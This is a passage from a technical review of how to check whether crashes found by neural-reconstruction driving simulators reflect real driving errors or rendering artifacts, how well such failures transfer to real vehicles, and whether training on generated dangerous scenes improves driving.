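The ratio compares rendered images with other rendered images, so it doesn't measure any loss already present when rendering from the recorded path. On 17 scenes, UniAD's detection score was 0.380 on real images and 0.265 on AETHER's renderings from that path. A step can therefore count as "trusted" even though the baseline it is compared with is only about 70% of real performance. If a renderer blurred every pedestrian equally from every position, the ratio would stay at 1 and every distance would count as trusted.

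Most of UniAD's drop in average precision comes from pedestrians. Its average precision fell from 0.345 to 0.137 for pedestrians, but only from 0.415 to 0.392 for vehicles. A trusted collision with a vehicle is therefore much better evidence of a driving error than a trusted collision with a pedestrian, but the flag treats them the same.

The heading limit has less evidence behind it than the radius, because Li and colleagues chose 10° without measuring how detection changes with heading. It still accounts for most of the untrusted steps. Their results for other limits imply that about 50% of at-fault collisions would be trusted with a 5° limit, and about 70% with a 15° limit.

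A planner also needs more than detection. UniAD's driving score was 0.52 when it started from the logged position and 0.25 when it started 3 m to the side, although its detector kept nearly all its precision. The flag can't show whether UniAD drives badly from unusual positions or the images damaged its map or its forecasts.

The flag's biggest weakness for altered logs is that it depends only on the ego vehicle's position. The recorded vehicles in these tests kept to their original paths, so they mostly showed sides that the cameras had captured. If the ego vehicle drives straight along its logged path and hits the van as it swings out across the lane, every step would still count as trusted, even if the van's visible side is rendered as a grey smear. Zhao and colleagues found that the rendering of one such vehicle can determine whether the ego vehicle crashes.

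A tester could add a second limit for each actor, based on how much the current view of it differs from the closest recorded view. Until someone adds this limit, a collision with an altered actor needs further checks even if it is trusted.

### Repeat the run

Suppose a search finds a run in which the van stops across the lane 30 m ahead and the ego vehicle hits it at 10 m/s without braking. A solvability check has already shown that a careful driver would have stopped. AETHER takes just over two minutes on one GPU to rerun a 12-second scene with UniAD, so an engineer has time to rerun one collision dozens of times.

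The easiest check is to rerun the same scene. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one scene in the CARLA simulator five times with the same traffic seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Two of the runs even started from an identical command.

Searching for crashes makes chance crashes more likely to turn up, just as it makes false failures from artifacts more likely to turn up. If a motion leads to a crash in only 5% of runs, repeating it ten times would show that the crash is rare, because the probability of five or more crashes in ten runs is less than 1 in 10,000.

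If the crash recurs in every run, chance is unlikely to explain it, but it could still be an artifact because the renderer repeats the same error in drawing the van. A crash that recurs in three runs out of ten may still be a real weakness, since real encounters also vary a little. The engineer should therefore record the crash rate instead of discarding the case.

Watching the scene before the ego vehicle arrives also helps identify simulator errors. Bulat and colleagues excluded two such scenes from every score. In one, a vending machine tipped over as soon as the simulator placed it. In the other, the oncoming cars crashed into each other.

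### Render the unaltered log

For the original drive, the engineer has both real and rendered sensor data and can run the system on each. *SaLF* (2025) does this for 187 highway recordings and compares the detections, the forecasts and the position planned for five seconds ahead. With its renderer, detection agreement was 0.78 and the planned positions were 0.83 m apart, compared with 0.74 and 0.99 m for UniSim. In AETHER's version of this check, UniAD's plans from real and restored images were 0.46 m apart on average.

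The engineer should compare that distance with how far the ego vehicle overlaps the van in the crash. If plans for the unaltered scene differ by half a metre and the ego vehicle only clips the van by 20 cm, the simulation isn't precise enough to support the result. If the ego vehicle drives into the middle of the van without braking, a half-metre difference hardly affects the result.

A large difference means that the reconstruction is unsuitable for this system, whatever happens after the edit. A small difference is evidence only about the surfaces that the sensors recorded, which exclude the van's far side and the kerb beneath it. The engineer can test the editing by removing the van and rendering it back in its recorded position. The AdvSim experiments lacked this control. If the system's plan changes, the edit has affected it even though nothing in the scene has moved.

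### Move the van in small steps

The engineer can next change the distance at which the van pulls out, for example from 15 m to 40 m in steps of 1 m, with several runs at each distance. Bulat and colleagues use this kind of test to find where a system's behaviour changes. They fit a curve to the results, which for the van would be

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x - x^*)}}$$

Here $P$ is the chance of avoiding the van when it pulls out at distance $x$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply that chance rises. At the boundary $x^*$, the ego vehicle avoids the van half the time.

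A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 15 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the boundary is at 16 m, the system is close to the physical limit and the crash at 30 m was an exception. If the boundary is at 35 m, the system needs 20 m more than it should, which at this speed means it brakes two seconds late.

Bulat and colleagues tested the driving system TFv6 on passing between two parked cars and found a clear boundary. As the gap narrowed, TFv6 stopped getting through cleanly at about 2.84 m and stopped trying at about 2.82 m, so it rarely tried a gap it couldn't manage.

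It behaved much more strangely near a vending machine and two waste bins, refusing to pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stuck out into the lane. It passed cleanly every time only at the position where the objects stuck out furthest. Something other than the available space was evidently affecting it, and Bulat and colleagues suggest it was reacting to the clutter.

A crash at 30 m, with safe runs at 29 m and 31 m, may come from an artifact that is visible from only one angle. But it could also be a real driving error, because a small change can make a planner swerve instead of brake. Crashes at every distance from 15 to 35 m make a momentary glitch unlikely, but they don't rule out a badly drawn van, which looks equally bad at all those distances.

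### Give the planner the van's true position

In a modular system, the engineer can replace the detector's output with the van's exact position and run the scene again. If the ego vehicle still crashes, the rendered images can't be the cause, because the planner no longer depends on them. The fault must be in the forecaster, the planner, the controller or the scene.

If the ego vehicle now avoids the van, the fault lies in the images or the detector, but this check doesn't show which. Exact positions also make the task easier than it would be on a real road. To make the comparison fairer, the engineer can supply the positions of only those actors that the sensors could have detected, and delay that data by the detector's usual response time.

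An end-to-end system usually has no input for such positions. The engineer can instead let a different planner drive the scene with exact information, but the result is harder to interpret. Bulat and colleagues tried this with a rule-based expert in scenes where a vending machine stuck out into the lane. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, although there was always enough room to pass. So an expert's crash doesn't show that the scene is impossible or that the simulator is broken.

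### Swap the renderer, then the van

One way to test whether a crash depends on the images is to change the renderer while keeping the traffic, vehicle model and starting state fixed. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes such a swap on 501 scenes, between a simulator that reconstructs each scene from its log and one that generates video. Four driving systems had the same safety ranking in both. This suggests that rankings can hold across renderers, but averages can agree even when individual collisions differ.

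Individual failures are less consistent across simulators, at least in simpler ones. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) searched for roads on which lane-keeping systems leave their lane. On average, only 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator also occurred in the others. The share rose to 70% when the search used two simulators at once and favoured roads on which both gave similar results. The simulators also model the car's motion differently, so differences in their images may not explain all of the disagreement.

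Agreement between two renderers is good evidence of a driving error only if the renderers don't share a fault. If a log never shows one side of a van, two reconstructions from that log will both lack that side and may produce the same false failure. Replacing the van with a complete 3D model is a better test of whether the missing side caused the failure.

Replacing the van with a different object at the same position can also help tell the two kinds of error apart. Bulat and colleagues placed fourteen objects at the same point beside the lane, with about 8 m of free road. The six systems they tested passed twelve of the objects cleanly in every run. TFv6 passed the other two, a vending machine and a plastic chair, cleanly in only one of three runs each. Since the space was the same, the object itself must have made the difference.

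If the crash disappears when the van is replaced with a complete model, an artifact is the likely cause, although the replacement may be easier to recognise than a real van. If the crash remains, the engineer can rule out the original van model as the cause, but not errors in the road, the lighting or the sensor simulation.

### Find the first wrong output

The simulator records every actor's true position, so the engineer can compare each module's output with the truth, step by step. Suppose the detector places the van within 30 cm of its true position as soon as the van moves, but the forecaster predicts for another second that it will stay at the kerb, so the plan continues straight ahead. The forecast is the first wrong output, and it causes the bad plan.

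A module's output should count as wrong only if its error is clearly worse than the module's usual error on the unaltered log, because detectors and forecasters always make small errors. The engineer can then correct the suspect output and run the scene again. If the crash disappears, that output contributed to it. If the crash still happens, either the error was harmless or there is another one later in the pipeline.

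Some end-to-end systems also have outputs that an engineer can inspect, such as the overhead map from the planner that Cao and colleagues used. However, a correct map doesn't rule out an error in the images, because the map may be only a by-product. The system can mark the van correctly and still plan from internal features that an image artifact has distorted.

### Reading the results together

These invented results for three crashes show how the checks combine:

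| Check | Crash A | Crash B | Crash C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner gets the van's true position | Still crashes | Avoids the van | Avoids the van |
| Second reconstruction from the same log | Still crashes | Still crashes | Still crashes |
| Complete 3D model of the van | Still crashes | Still crashes | Avoids the van |
| First wrong output | Plan | Detection | Detection |

Crash A comes from a planning fault. Crash C probably comes from the side of the van that is missing in both reconstructions. Crash B seems to come from a real weakness in the detector, but this diagnosis is the least certain of the three, because any remaining fault in the images would produce the same pattern.

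Suppose two-thirds of the crashes that a search flags are false, as in the invented example of the 75 random attempts, and that 90% of real failures still occur after the van model is changed, compared with 30% of false ones. A flagged crash that still occurs after the change then has a 40% chance of being false, down from 67%. A second, independent check with the same rates would lower the chance to 18%. In practice the second check helps less, because most of the checks use the same reconstruction.

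### Reporting results with and without artifacts

Robot benchmarks also count some simulator errors as robot failures, and one audit traced many of these false failures to a single setting. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SimuGuard, a program that records every step of the physics simulation and looks for objects that suddenly move without a plausible cause. In one task, a robot places a can in a basket, and the can's speed then jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s within one simulation step. The can flies out, and the benchmark counts a failure.

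The physics engine had wrongly calculated that the can and the basket wall overlapped by about 2 cm, and forced them apart. The benchmark's own demonstration program, which receives the exact position of every object, failed 22 times on this task, and 16 of those failures included such an ejection. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the failures with a limit on how fast the engine could separate objects, 13 succeeded.

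They compared four ways of scoring two robot control systems on five tasks that involve containers:

| Way of scoring | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| As the benchmark reports it | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Affected episodes replayed with the limit on briefly | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Affected episodes left out | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New episodes with the limit on throughout | 87.1% | 78.4% |

Leaving out the affected episodes reverses the order of the two systems. It is also valid only if those episodes were no harder than the rest, which is doubtful because they include 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures. Keeping the limit on throughout changed the task. Repairing the engine was the best solution. Afterwards, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89, and HyVLA in 94, up from 90.

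Driving tests can't use the replay method, because images don't affect how vehicles move. If an engineer replays the recorded steering and braking with a better image of the van, the ego vehicle follows the same path into the same crash. The driving system has to run again with the new image and make new decisions.

Zhou and colleagues recommend stating how many episodes contain an artifact and giving the success rate without them, and this advice does apply here. In AETHER's reactive runs, the ego vehicle caused a collision in 139 of 656 cases, or 21%. Counting only collisions in trusted steps gives about 14%. That figure is too favourable, because it excludes the doubtful collisions but includes the safe runs that also left the trusted region. Depending on the planner, 35% to 68% of runs left it at some point. A fair comparison would exclude all of those runs, whether or not they ended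 in a collision.

A person also needs to check automatic flags. On two other robot benchmarks, only 26% and 30% of the SimuGuard flags that people reviewed were real artifacts. Dropping every flagged episode would have removed many genuine results.

For tests in generated scenes, *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting valid failures as a share of valid failures, artifacts and invalid scenes combined. A search that produces 12 valid failures, 8 artifacts and no invalid scenes would score 60%. Duplicates are counted in a separate category, so 20 nearly identical crashes into the same van aren't reported as 20 different failures.

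## Do the failures found in simulation happen with real vehicles?

Changing the renderer, the traffic or the van's 3D model can expose a simulator error, but finding out whether a real car would hit the van requires staging the same encounter with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for a pedestrian crossing. They recreated two simulated failures on a test track in a total of eight runs, five of which were unsafe. Their simulated scenes came from a virtual copy of the track, though, and there is much less evidence about failures found by altering driving logs.

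### Three claims about accuracy

Someone who says that a simulator matches reality may mean that average scores agree, that the simulator ranks driving systems in the right order, or that the same scene causes the same failure. Only the last of these is transfer. (The AdvSim tests that ran one system's scenes on other systems measured something else, since they never left simulation.)

The difference matters, because the first two claims can be true when the last is false. Suppose two driving systems face the same 100 encounters in simulation and on a track, with these invented results:

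| System | Failures in simulation | Failures on the track | Encounters that failed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 4 |

The averages agree exactly, and both tests rank A above B. But the simulated and track failures overlap no more than they would by chance. When one of B's simulated failures is repeated on the track, B has a one in five chance of failing, the same as in an encounter picked at random. This simulator would therefore help a company choose between A and B, but not work out what to fix.

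### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont and colleagues worked at GoMentum Station, a test facility in California. They drove around part of the site to collect LiDAR data and photographs, turned these into a textured 3D mesh, and loaded it into a simulator based on a game engine. The open-source driving system Apollo drove both the simulated car and a real Lincoln MKZ.

In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road at 1 m/s, stops partway and then walks on. The runs varied in when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they paused. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, so at this limit the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead is 40 cm from the bumper, and the actual gap is smaller.

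Of 1,294 simulated combinations, 2% were unsafe. Seven cases were then chosen for the track, including three "marginal" ones, which were safe in simulation but close to unsafe combinations. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
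| Robustly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. It had braked at first, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated. Of the 15 runs that simulation had predicted to be safe, 14 were safe.

Five of the eight predicted failures (62.5%) were unsafe in the real runs, but with so few runs the 95% interval is about 31% to 86%, so it remains unclear whether most predicted failures would recur. For the cases predicted to be safe, the interval for the share that were safe is about 70% to 99%. The simulation did pick out more dangerous cases. If the six unsafe runs had fallen at random among the 23, five or more would have landed in the predicted-failure group less than 1% of the time.

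These calculations also treat the runs as independent, but the eight runs repeat only two cases, both from the same cluster of simulated failures. Fremont and colleagues left out a second group of failures because the track equipment made them harder to stage. The count of unsafe runs also depends on how "unsafe" is defined. In one run the closest distance was 2.44 m, so with a limit of 2.4 m the count would be four out of eight.

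Runs of the same case varied a lot:

| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance on the track |
|---|---|---|
| First predicted failure | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m |
| Second predicted failure | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m |
| Marginal case with the widest spread | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m |
| Marginal case with the unsafe run | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m |

At least one test run of each predicted failure was safe, so a study with only one run of each could have confirmed both failures or neither.

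Some of this spread probably came from the staging. The platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a timer ran out. To separate staging errors from simulator errors, Fremont and colleagues used the recorded motion from four track runs to simulate each run five more times. The car's real and simulated paths differed by about 1 m on average. On a measure that combines distance and timing, the largest differences were 5 to 11 metres or seconds. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed, but by less. The paper doesn't report whether the simulations reproduced each run's safe or unsafe outcome, so either kind of error could explain the three runs that were safe despite a predicted failure.

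The causes of the unsafe runs also varied. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, the planner kept switching between giving way and going first. Of the two unsafe runs in the first case, one was caused by a missed detection and the other by bad planning. A failure found in simulation can happen on the road for a different reason, and then fixing the simulated fault may not prevent the real crash.

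Fremont and colleagues used neither a neural reconstruction nor an altered driving log, so their 62.5% figure doesn't apply to methods such as AdvSim or RiskStage. Failures found by these methods might transfer better to real vehicles, because reconstructed sensor data look more like real data. They might also transfer worse, because altered logs can expose surfaces that were never recorded, and searches guided towards failures can select for rendering errors. Fremont and colleagues avoided the search problem by sampling their cases without steering towards failures.

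### Small cars and altered images

A larger comparison, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), used a 1:16 scale car on an 11 m indoor track and a simulated copy of the track. Three networks steered the car from camera images. The researchers altered the images while the car was moving, either with ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog and noise, or with adversarial patterns computed to push the steering to one side. They scored each lap from 0 to 15 by how badly and how early the car left the track.

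| Change to the images | Pairs of laps | Same score | Worse in simulation | Worse on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corruptions | 285 | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 56% | 44% | 0% |

The figures for matching scores include laps that went well both in simulation and on the real track, so they don't measure the share of failures that transferred. When the scores didn't match, the simulated car more often did better than the real one under ordinary corruptions, but always did worse under adversarial patterns. One network, Chauffeur, failed in eight of its 12 simulated laps and none of its 12 real ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that clean simulated images are easier to attack than noisy real ones. If the same holds for adversarial searches over traffic, they would produce more false failures than random testing does, but this experiment can't establish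 that because it had no other road users.

The study is also a flawed test of transfer because the researchers trained one set of networks on simulated images and another on real images. The two cars therefore ran different software, and some mismatches may come from the networks rather than the simulator.

In normal driving, the distributions of steering angles in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the track differed. Someone who compared only the steering would have wrongly concluded that the simulator was accurate.

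The real car also failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car had passed. Stocco and colleagues found that they could catch 21 of those failures by running on the real car only the 42 tests in which the network had been less certain of its steering in simulation.

The simulated vehicle's physics can also be wrong, even if the images look realistic. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) compared CARLA with a real Mini Cooper in J-turns, in which a reversing car spins through 180°. The change of heading and the sideways slip matched, but the forces and the body roll did not. Emergency swerves also depend on how much force the tyres can produce, so a simulated car might avoid the van where a real one would slide into it, or the reverse.

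### A reconstructed street and a real car

Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, come closer to testing reconstruction itself. They recorded a drive along a 450 m residential street in Munich and rebuilt it in CARLA, with the road layout and the parked cars. A network that steers from a single camera then drove the street at a steady 20 km/h under three conditions, with three runs of each:

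| Condition | Failed runs | Share of the route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Real car, real street | 0 of 3 | 100% |
| Simulation with images from a Gaussian reconstruction | 0 of 3 | 100% |
| Simulation with CARLA's own images | 3 of 3 | 20 to 23% |

With CARLA's own images, the car left the road twice and hit a parked car once. The real car did neither, so these were false failures, and they did not occur with the reconstructed images. This is the clearest evidence with a full-size car that reconstruction can make a closed-loop test more accurate.

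But the paths still didn't match well. With the reconstructed images, the simulated car was outside the driving corridor at 67.3% of the measured positions, and at those positions it was outside by about half a metre on average. This doesn't matter much on an empty street, but if a van pulls out and the car passes it with 20 cm to spare, a half-metre difference determines whether there is a crash.

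Three runs is also a small sample. A car that fails 63% of the time would still complete three in a row about 5% of the time. More importantly, the tested car was the only thing moving on the street, and the reconstruction never predicted a failure that could be checked with the real car. The experiment shows that reconstruction can prevent some false failures, but not whether the remaining failures are real.

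### The missing test for altered logs

Two searches of research preprints from 2025 onward turned up no study that altered a reconstructed log, found a failure, and then staged the same encounter with a real vehicle on a track or road. The searches didn't cover news reports or company websites, and a company may well have run such a test without publishing it.

This kind of evidence seems scarce in the wider literature. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real tests. Of these, 132 compare simulation with reality directly or under matched conditions. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. Most of the rest measure properties such as detection accuracy, image similarity or speed.

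Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false alarms (their term for false failures) from false confidence, in which the system fails only in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time, while false confidence can put a dangerous car on the road. They call for sets of paired simulated and physical runs, with results reported for all four combinations of pass and fail. The share of simulated failures that also occur in reality covers only two of these combinations, and it leaves out the encounters that simulation wrongly passed.

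*Video2Track* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes tests with real vehicles easier to stage. It takes an interaction from a video of real traffic, such as a cut-in or a left turn across oncoming traffic, and finds a place on a test track where two vehicles can repeat it. During the test, the other vehicle adjusts its path to the tested car's movements, aiming for a chosen time gap between one vehicle leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. In track tests with four target gaps, the average smallest gap was within 0.5 seconds of each target.

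This would help when a real van has to meet a real car at the right moment. However, the method moves the interaction to a different road, so it discards the buildings, parked cars and lighting that may have contributed to the failure in the original scene. An adversary that adapts also moves differently in each run, which makes a particular encounter hard to repeat.

Another option is to test a real car in virtual traffic. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform on which adversarial traffic adapts to a physical vehicle as it drives. This removes the danger of a real collision and tests the real brakes and steering. But the car's information about vehicles that exist only in the simulator is also simulated, so the test can't show whether real sensors would have detected them.

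### Evidence about rankings

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* ranks four driving systems by their collisions and departures from the road, and the ranking is the same with generated images as with reconstructed ones. The report concludes that its generator is a faithful stand-in for the real world when comparing driving systems. Its stated reason is that NVIDIA's reconstruction renderer, NuRec, is close to reality near the recorded path.

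That conclusion goes well beyond the data, because no real car drove any of the scenes. The four systems were also fairly similar. Three were the same model, Alpamayo 1.5, with four cameras, two cameras or one, and they ranked in that order in both simulators, as anyone would expect. Given that order, the fourth system could rank in any of four places, so two simulators that placed it at random would agree a quarter of the time. The fourth system came first in both simulators, and it was built from the generative model.

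*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It reports that several driving methods ranked in the same order on a full-size vehicle as they did in CARLA. However, it didn't use reconstructed logs, and a matching ranking doesn't establish that any individual crash in simulation would also happen with a real vehicle.

Agreement between simulators has a similar limit. Sorokin and colleagues call a failure "valid" if it occurs in all three of the simulators they used. But all three could share a fault, such as tyres that grip too well.

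A company's claim that its simulator is "accurate" or "realistic" therefore means little unless the company says which metric it used. The claim could refer to how images look, how many vehicles a detector finds, how far apart two planned paths are, or how often a crash recurs. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) judged a simulator by its purpose, since one that is good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception. They also said that even Gaussian reconstructions still poorly reproduce materials, reflections and objects that change shape. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that Euro NCAP's protocol for virtual tests requires physical checks but permits idealised perception, so a simulator could meet it without anyone having checked its camera images.

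### A test that would settle the question

Testing transfer for altered logs would require a car, a track and some care over the choice of scenes. The logs should come from the track itself, because a public street is hard to close and a different street would change what the sensors record. The study could then run as follows:

1. Record ordinary drives past a soft target, such as a foam van on a low motorised platform, and reconstruct them. Fix the version of the driving system for the rest of the study.
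2. Search the reconstructed scenes for failures. Keep those that are solvable and that the platform can physically perform.
3. For each failure, find a control from the same log, in which the van moves at a similar speed and leaves a similar time-to-collision but the simulated car responds safely.
4. Have someone outside the track team draw pairs at random and shuffle them. The team receives only the motions, without the predictions.
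5. Stage each motion several times, and judge every run by a limit set in advance.
6. Reveal the predictions, and report the share of unsafe runs in each group.

The controls make the result interpretable. If 60% of the predicted failures and 5% of the controls are unsafe on the track, the simulator has identified real weaknesses. If the figures are 60% and 55%, the car is bad at avoiding vans that pull out in general, and the simulator's prediction added almost no information. If both are 5%, most of the failures found in simulation do not happen with the real car.

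The controls also need to closely match the predicted failures. In the GoMentum tests, the pedestrian set off later in both predicted failures than in any of the safe cases. A tester without a simulator would have made the same predictions by guessing that late starts are dangerous. However, matched controls are harder for a simulator to predict correctly, so they will exaggerate how often it misses failures in ordinary scenes. A separate random sample of scenes that passed in simulation would give a fairer estimate of that rate.

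Blinding matters because people's expectations can influence the outcome. A safety driver who expects a crash may brake early, and an engineer who expects a failure may blame a safe run on bad setup and repeat it. The team should set tolerances for the van's timing and position beforehand, and discard any run outside them before looking at what the car did. At 8 m/s, a van that starts 0.3 seconds late is 2.4 m out of place, which is enough to turn a collision into a miss.

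*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) uses part of this design, with a small rover that follows a taped track. The researchers picked 30 image alterations that made the rover leave the track in simulation and 30 that didn't, choosing each group to cover a range, such as from early to late failures. They then ran each alteration once on the physical rover, regularly checking its battery and its normal driving. Their measures of agreement include recall, the share of the physical failures that simulation had predicted. Recall depends on the even split between the groups. If only a small share of all alterations fail in simulation, the many that pass could contain far more missed failures than a sample of 30 suggests. The share of unsafe runs within each group doesn't depend on the split.

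For estimating the share of predicted failures that recur with real vehicles, the number of scenes matters more than the number of runs. If 18 of 30 predicted failures recurred, the 95% interval for the true share would be about 42% to 75%. With 60 of 100, it would narrow to about 50% to 69%. Repeating one scene 100 times would provide very little information about other scenes, but a few repeats are still necessary because the GoMentum runs varied so much.

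The work required is considerable but not prohibitive. At GoMentum, about eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day for around 25 runs. At that rate, including setup, testing 30 failures and 30 controls four times each would take 240 runs, or about ten days.

The same runs could test the methods for spotting simulator errors. If the sample included collisions from inside and outside AETHER's trusted steps, the results would show whether the trusted ones recur more often. The team could also feed the van's recorded motion back into the simulator after each run. If the simulated van still crashes where the real one stopped, the van's timing can't explain the difference, and the engineers can compare the real and simulated sensor data to find where the two drives first diverged.

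## Does training on generated dangerous scenes make driving safer?

Engineers also use altered logs to train driving systems, hoping that practice with a van pulling out, for example, will help the system handle the next one better. In simulation this usually works. Reported collision rates have fallen by between 2% and nearly half, though some of that improvement would probably have happened without the generated scenes. There is much less evidence that the training works on real roads.

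An engineer can test a driving system on an altered scene by checking whether it crashed, but training it also requires some way to specify what it should have done. Once the engineer has moved a van in the scene, the log can't provide this, because the recorded driver was responding to the van's original position.

### Where the correct action comes from

The simplest way to train on an altered scene is to have the driving system imitate the human driver's recorded path. Wang and colleagues could do this because AdvSim discards any altered motion that would hit that path. But the human driver never saw the altered scene. Suppose they passed a parked van at 10 m/s, and in the altered scene the van pulls halfway out and stops 30 cm from the recorded path. The path is still free of collisions, so training pushes the system to pass within 30 cm of the van at 10 m/s and penalises it for slowing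 down.

Engineers can instead compute a path that avoids the van. For CriticalScenes, Theocharous and colleagues used Hybrid A*, a path-planning algorithm that respects a car's turning limits, to find a swerve that later rejoins the route. In other scenes, the car in the example brakes along its recorded path. The swerves begin about 25 m before the collision point, which is 2.5 seconds away at 10 m/s. If a parked lorry hides the van until 1.5 seconds before impact, the swerve begins while the road still looks empty. The system can't learn the real reason for the swerve, so it may learn to swerve near lorries.

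*Talks*, a page of lecture summaries from the research organisation KE:SAI, describes the same problem in LEAD, a 2026 study of simulated expert drivers. The experts reacted to hazards that the student system couldn't see and left unsafe margins. Infractions fell sharply after the researchers limited the experts to what the student could perceive and gave the student more detailed navigation targets.

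Xie and colleagues compute RiskStage's examples by comparing the recorded path, several car-following paths and the avoidance manoeuvres from their solvability check. They prefer paths with more clearance, but clearance beyond 48 cm makes no difference, so an example may pass within half a metre of the van. Each example starts from the recorded position, and its images show the view from there. The system therefore trains on starting to evade, but never on views from halfway through a swerve. CriticalScenes includes those views because it renders its images along the avoidance path.

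Reinforcement learning needs no example path, only a reward for good outcomes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, start with recorded moments in which the system's plan would hit something or leave the road. They rebuild these moments with Gaussians and vary the traffic with a diffusion model, for example by giving a nearby vehicle a destination within a metre or two of the ego vehicle's own. At each step, the driving system earns

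$$r = r_{col}\,r_{road} \times \frac{5\,r_{prog} + 5\,r_{ttc} + 2\,r_{comf}}{12}$$

The term $r_{col}$ is 0 if the ego vehicle is at fault in a collision with a moving road user, and $r_{road}$ is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. Otherwise, each is normally 1. The progress term, $r_{prog}$, ranges from 0 to 1. Of the last two terms, one is 1 if the time-to-collision is above one second, and the other is 1 if the ride is comfortable. Each is otherwise 0.

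A car that stops behind the van and never moves again scores 7/12, or 0.58, at every step. A car that squeezes past at full speed with less than a second to spare also scores 0.58, while one that passes safely at 80% of full progress scores 0.92. If the weights for progress and time-to-collision were 2 and 8 instead of 5 and 5, waiting forever would score 0.83, and the system would gain little by moving. *World Engine* reports that equal weights helped to avoid both endless waiting and risky passing. A further penalty keeps the system close to its original behaviour, so that it can still drive normally.

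### Retraining P3

Wang and colleagues first trained P3 for 80,000 steps on ordinary data. They then trained it for up to another 10,000 steps on AdvSim's scenes, or on hard but unaltered recordings as a control. The table shows collision rates within five seconds:

| P3's training | Altered scenes | Original scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% | 8.5% |
| With hard real scenes | 21.1% | 7.0% |
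| With AdvSim scenes | 17.7% | 7.3% |

Training on the hard real scenes produced 10.9 points of the 14.3-point fall on altered scenes, or about three-quarters. The remaining 3.4 points amount to roughly 14 of the 409 scenes. If the samples were independent, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Both versions drove through the same scenes, which makes the comparison more precise, but the published rates don't show how many scenes had a different outcome.

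Even the larger fall is hard to interpret, because AdvSim selected these scenes to make the original P3 drive as badly as possible. Any change to P3 would probably lower its collision rate on them, since the changed system would have somewhat different weaknesses. PLT collided in only 22.2% of the same scenes, although it is worse than P3 in the original scenes. A new search against the retrained P3 would be a fairer test, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

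After retraining, P3's average collision rate fell from 11.3% to 9.2% on scenes that AdvSim had found against the other three systems. This is better evidence of a general improvement, because AdvSim hadn't selected those scenes for P3's weaknesses. But the gain is much smaller, and there are no matching results for the version trained on hard real scenes.

The altered scenes for training and testing all came from the same search method and LiDAR simulator. The human driver's path is never blocked in these scenes, so P3 could also do better by staying closer to what a human would have done in the unaltered traffic, even if it had not learned to respond to the altered vehicle. Its average distance from the human path in the altered scenes did fall, from 6.63 m to 5.72 m.

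P3's driving didn't get noticeably worse in the original scenes, which contain real sensor data. It had about five fewer collisions there after training on AdvSim's scenes and about six fewer after training on the hard real ones, though its average lateral acceleration rose slightly in both cases. These tests were all open-loop, so they didn't measure P3's closed-loop driving.

### Better plans, worse driving

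Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three camera-based planners on RiskStage's scenes. To separate the effect of the dangerous motion from the effect of getting used to rendered images, they also trained control versions for just as long on renderings of the original scenes. On 150 test scenes, 119 of them altered, the planners' open-loop collision rates were 8.6% to 12.5% lower than the controls'. The rates were 16.9% for UniAD (19.3% for its control), 19.5% for VAD (21.4%) and 16.7% for DiffusionDrive (19.1%).

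The control version of VAD did worse than the published version, which collided in 20.4% of cases, so about half of VAD's gain only offset the harm from training on renderings. Each result also comes from a single random seed, so it is unclear how much of a two-point difference would remain if the experiment were repeated.

Because RiskStage generated and rendered the scenes for both training and testing, Xie and colleagues also tested the planners on scenes from two video-based methods, Challenger and SafeMVDrive. Collision rates fell for all three planners on both sets, by between 0.1 and 4.0 percentage points. This makes it less likely that the planners had only adapted to RiskStage's renderer. The Challenger test is only partly independent, though, because RiskStage uses Challenger's diffusion model to propose its adversaries' motions.

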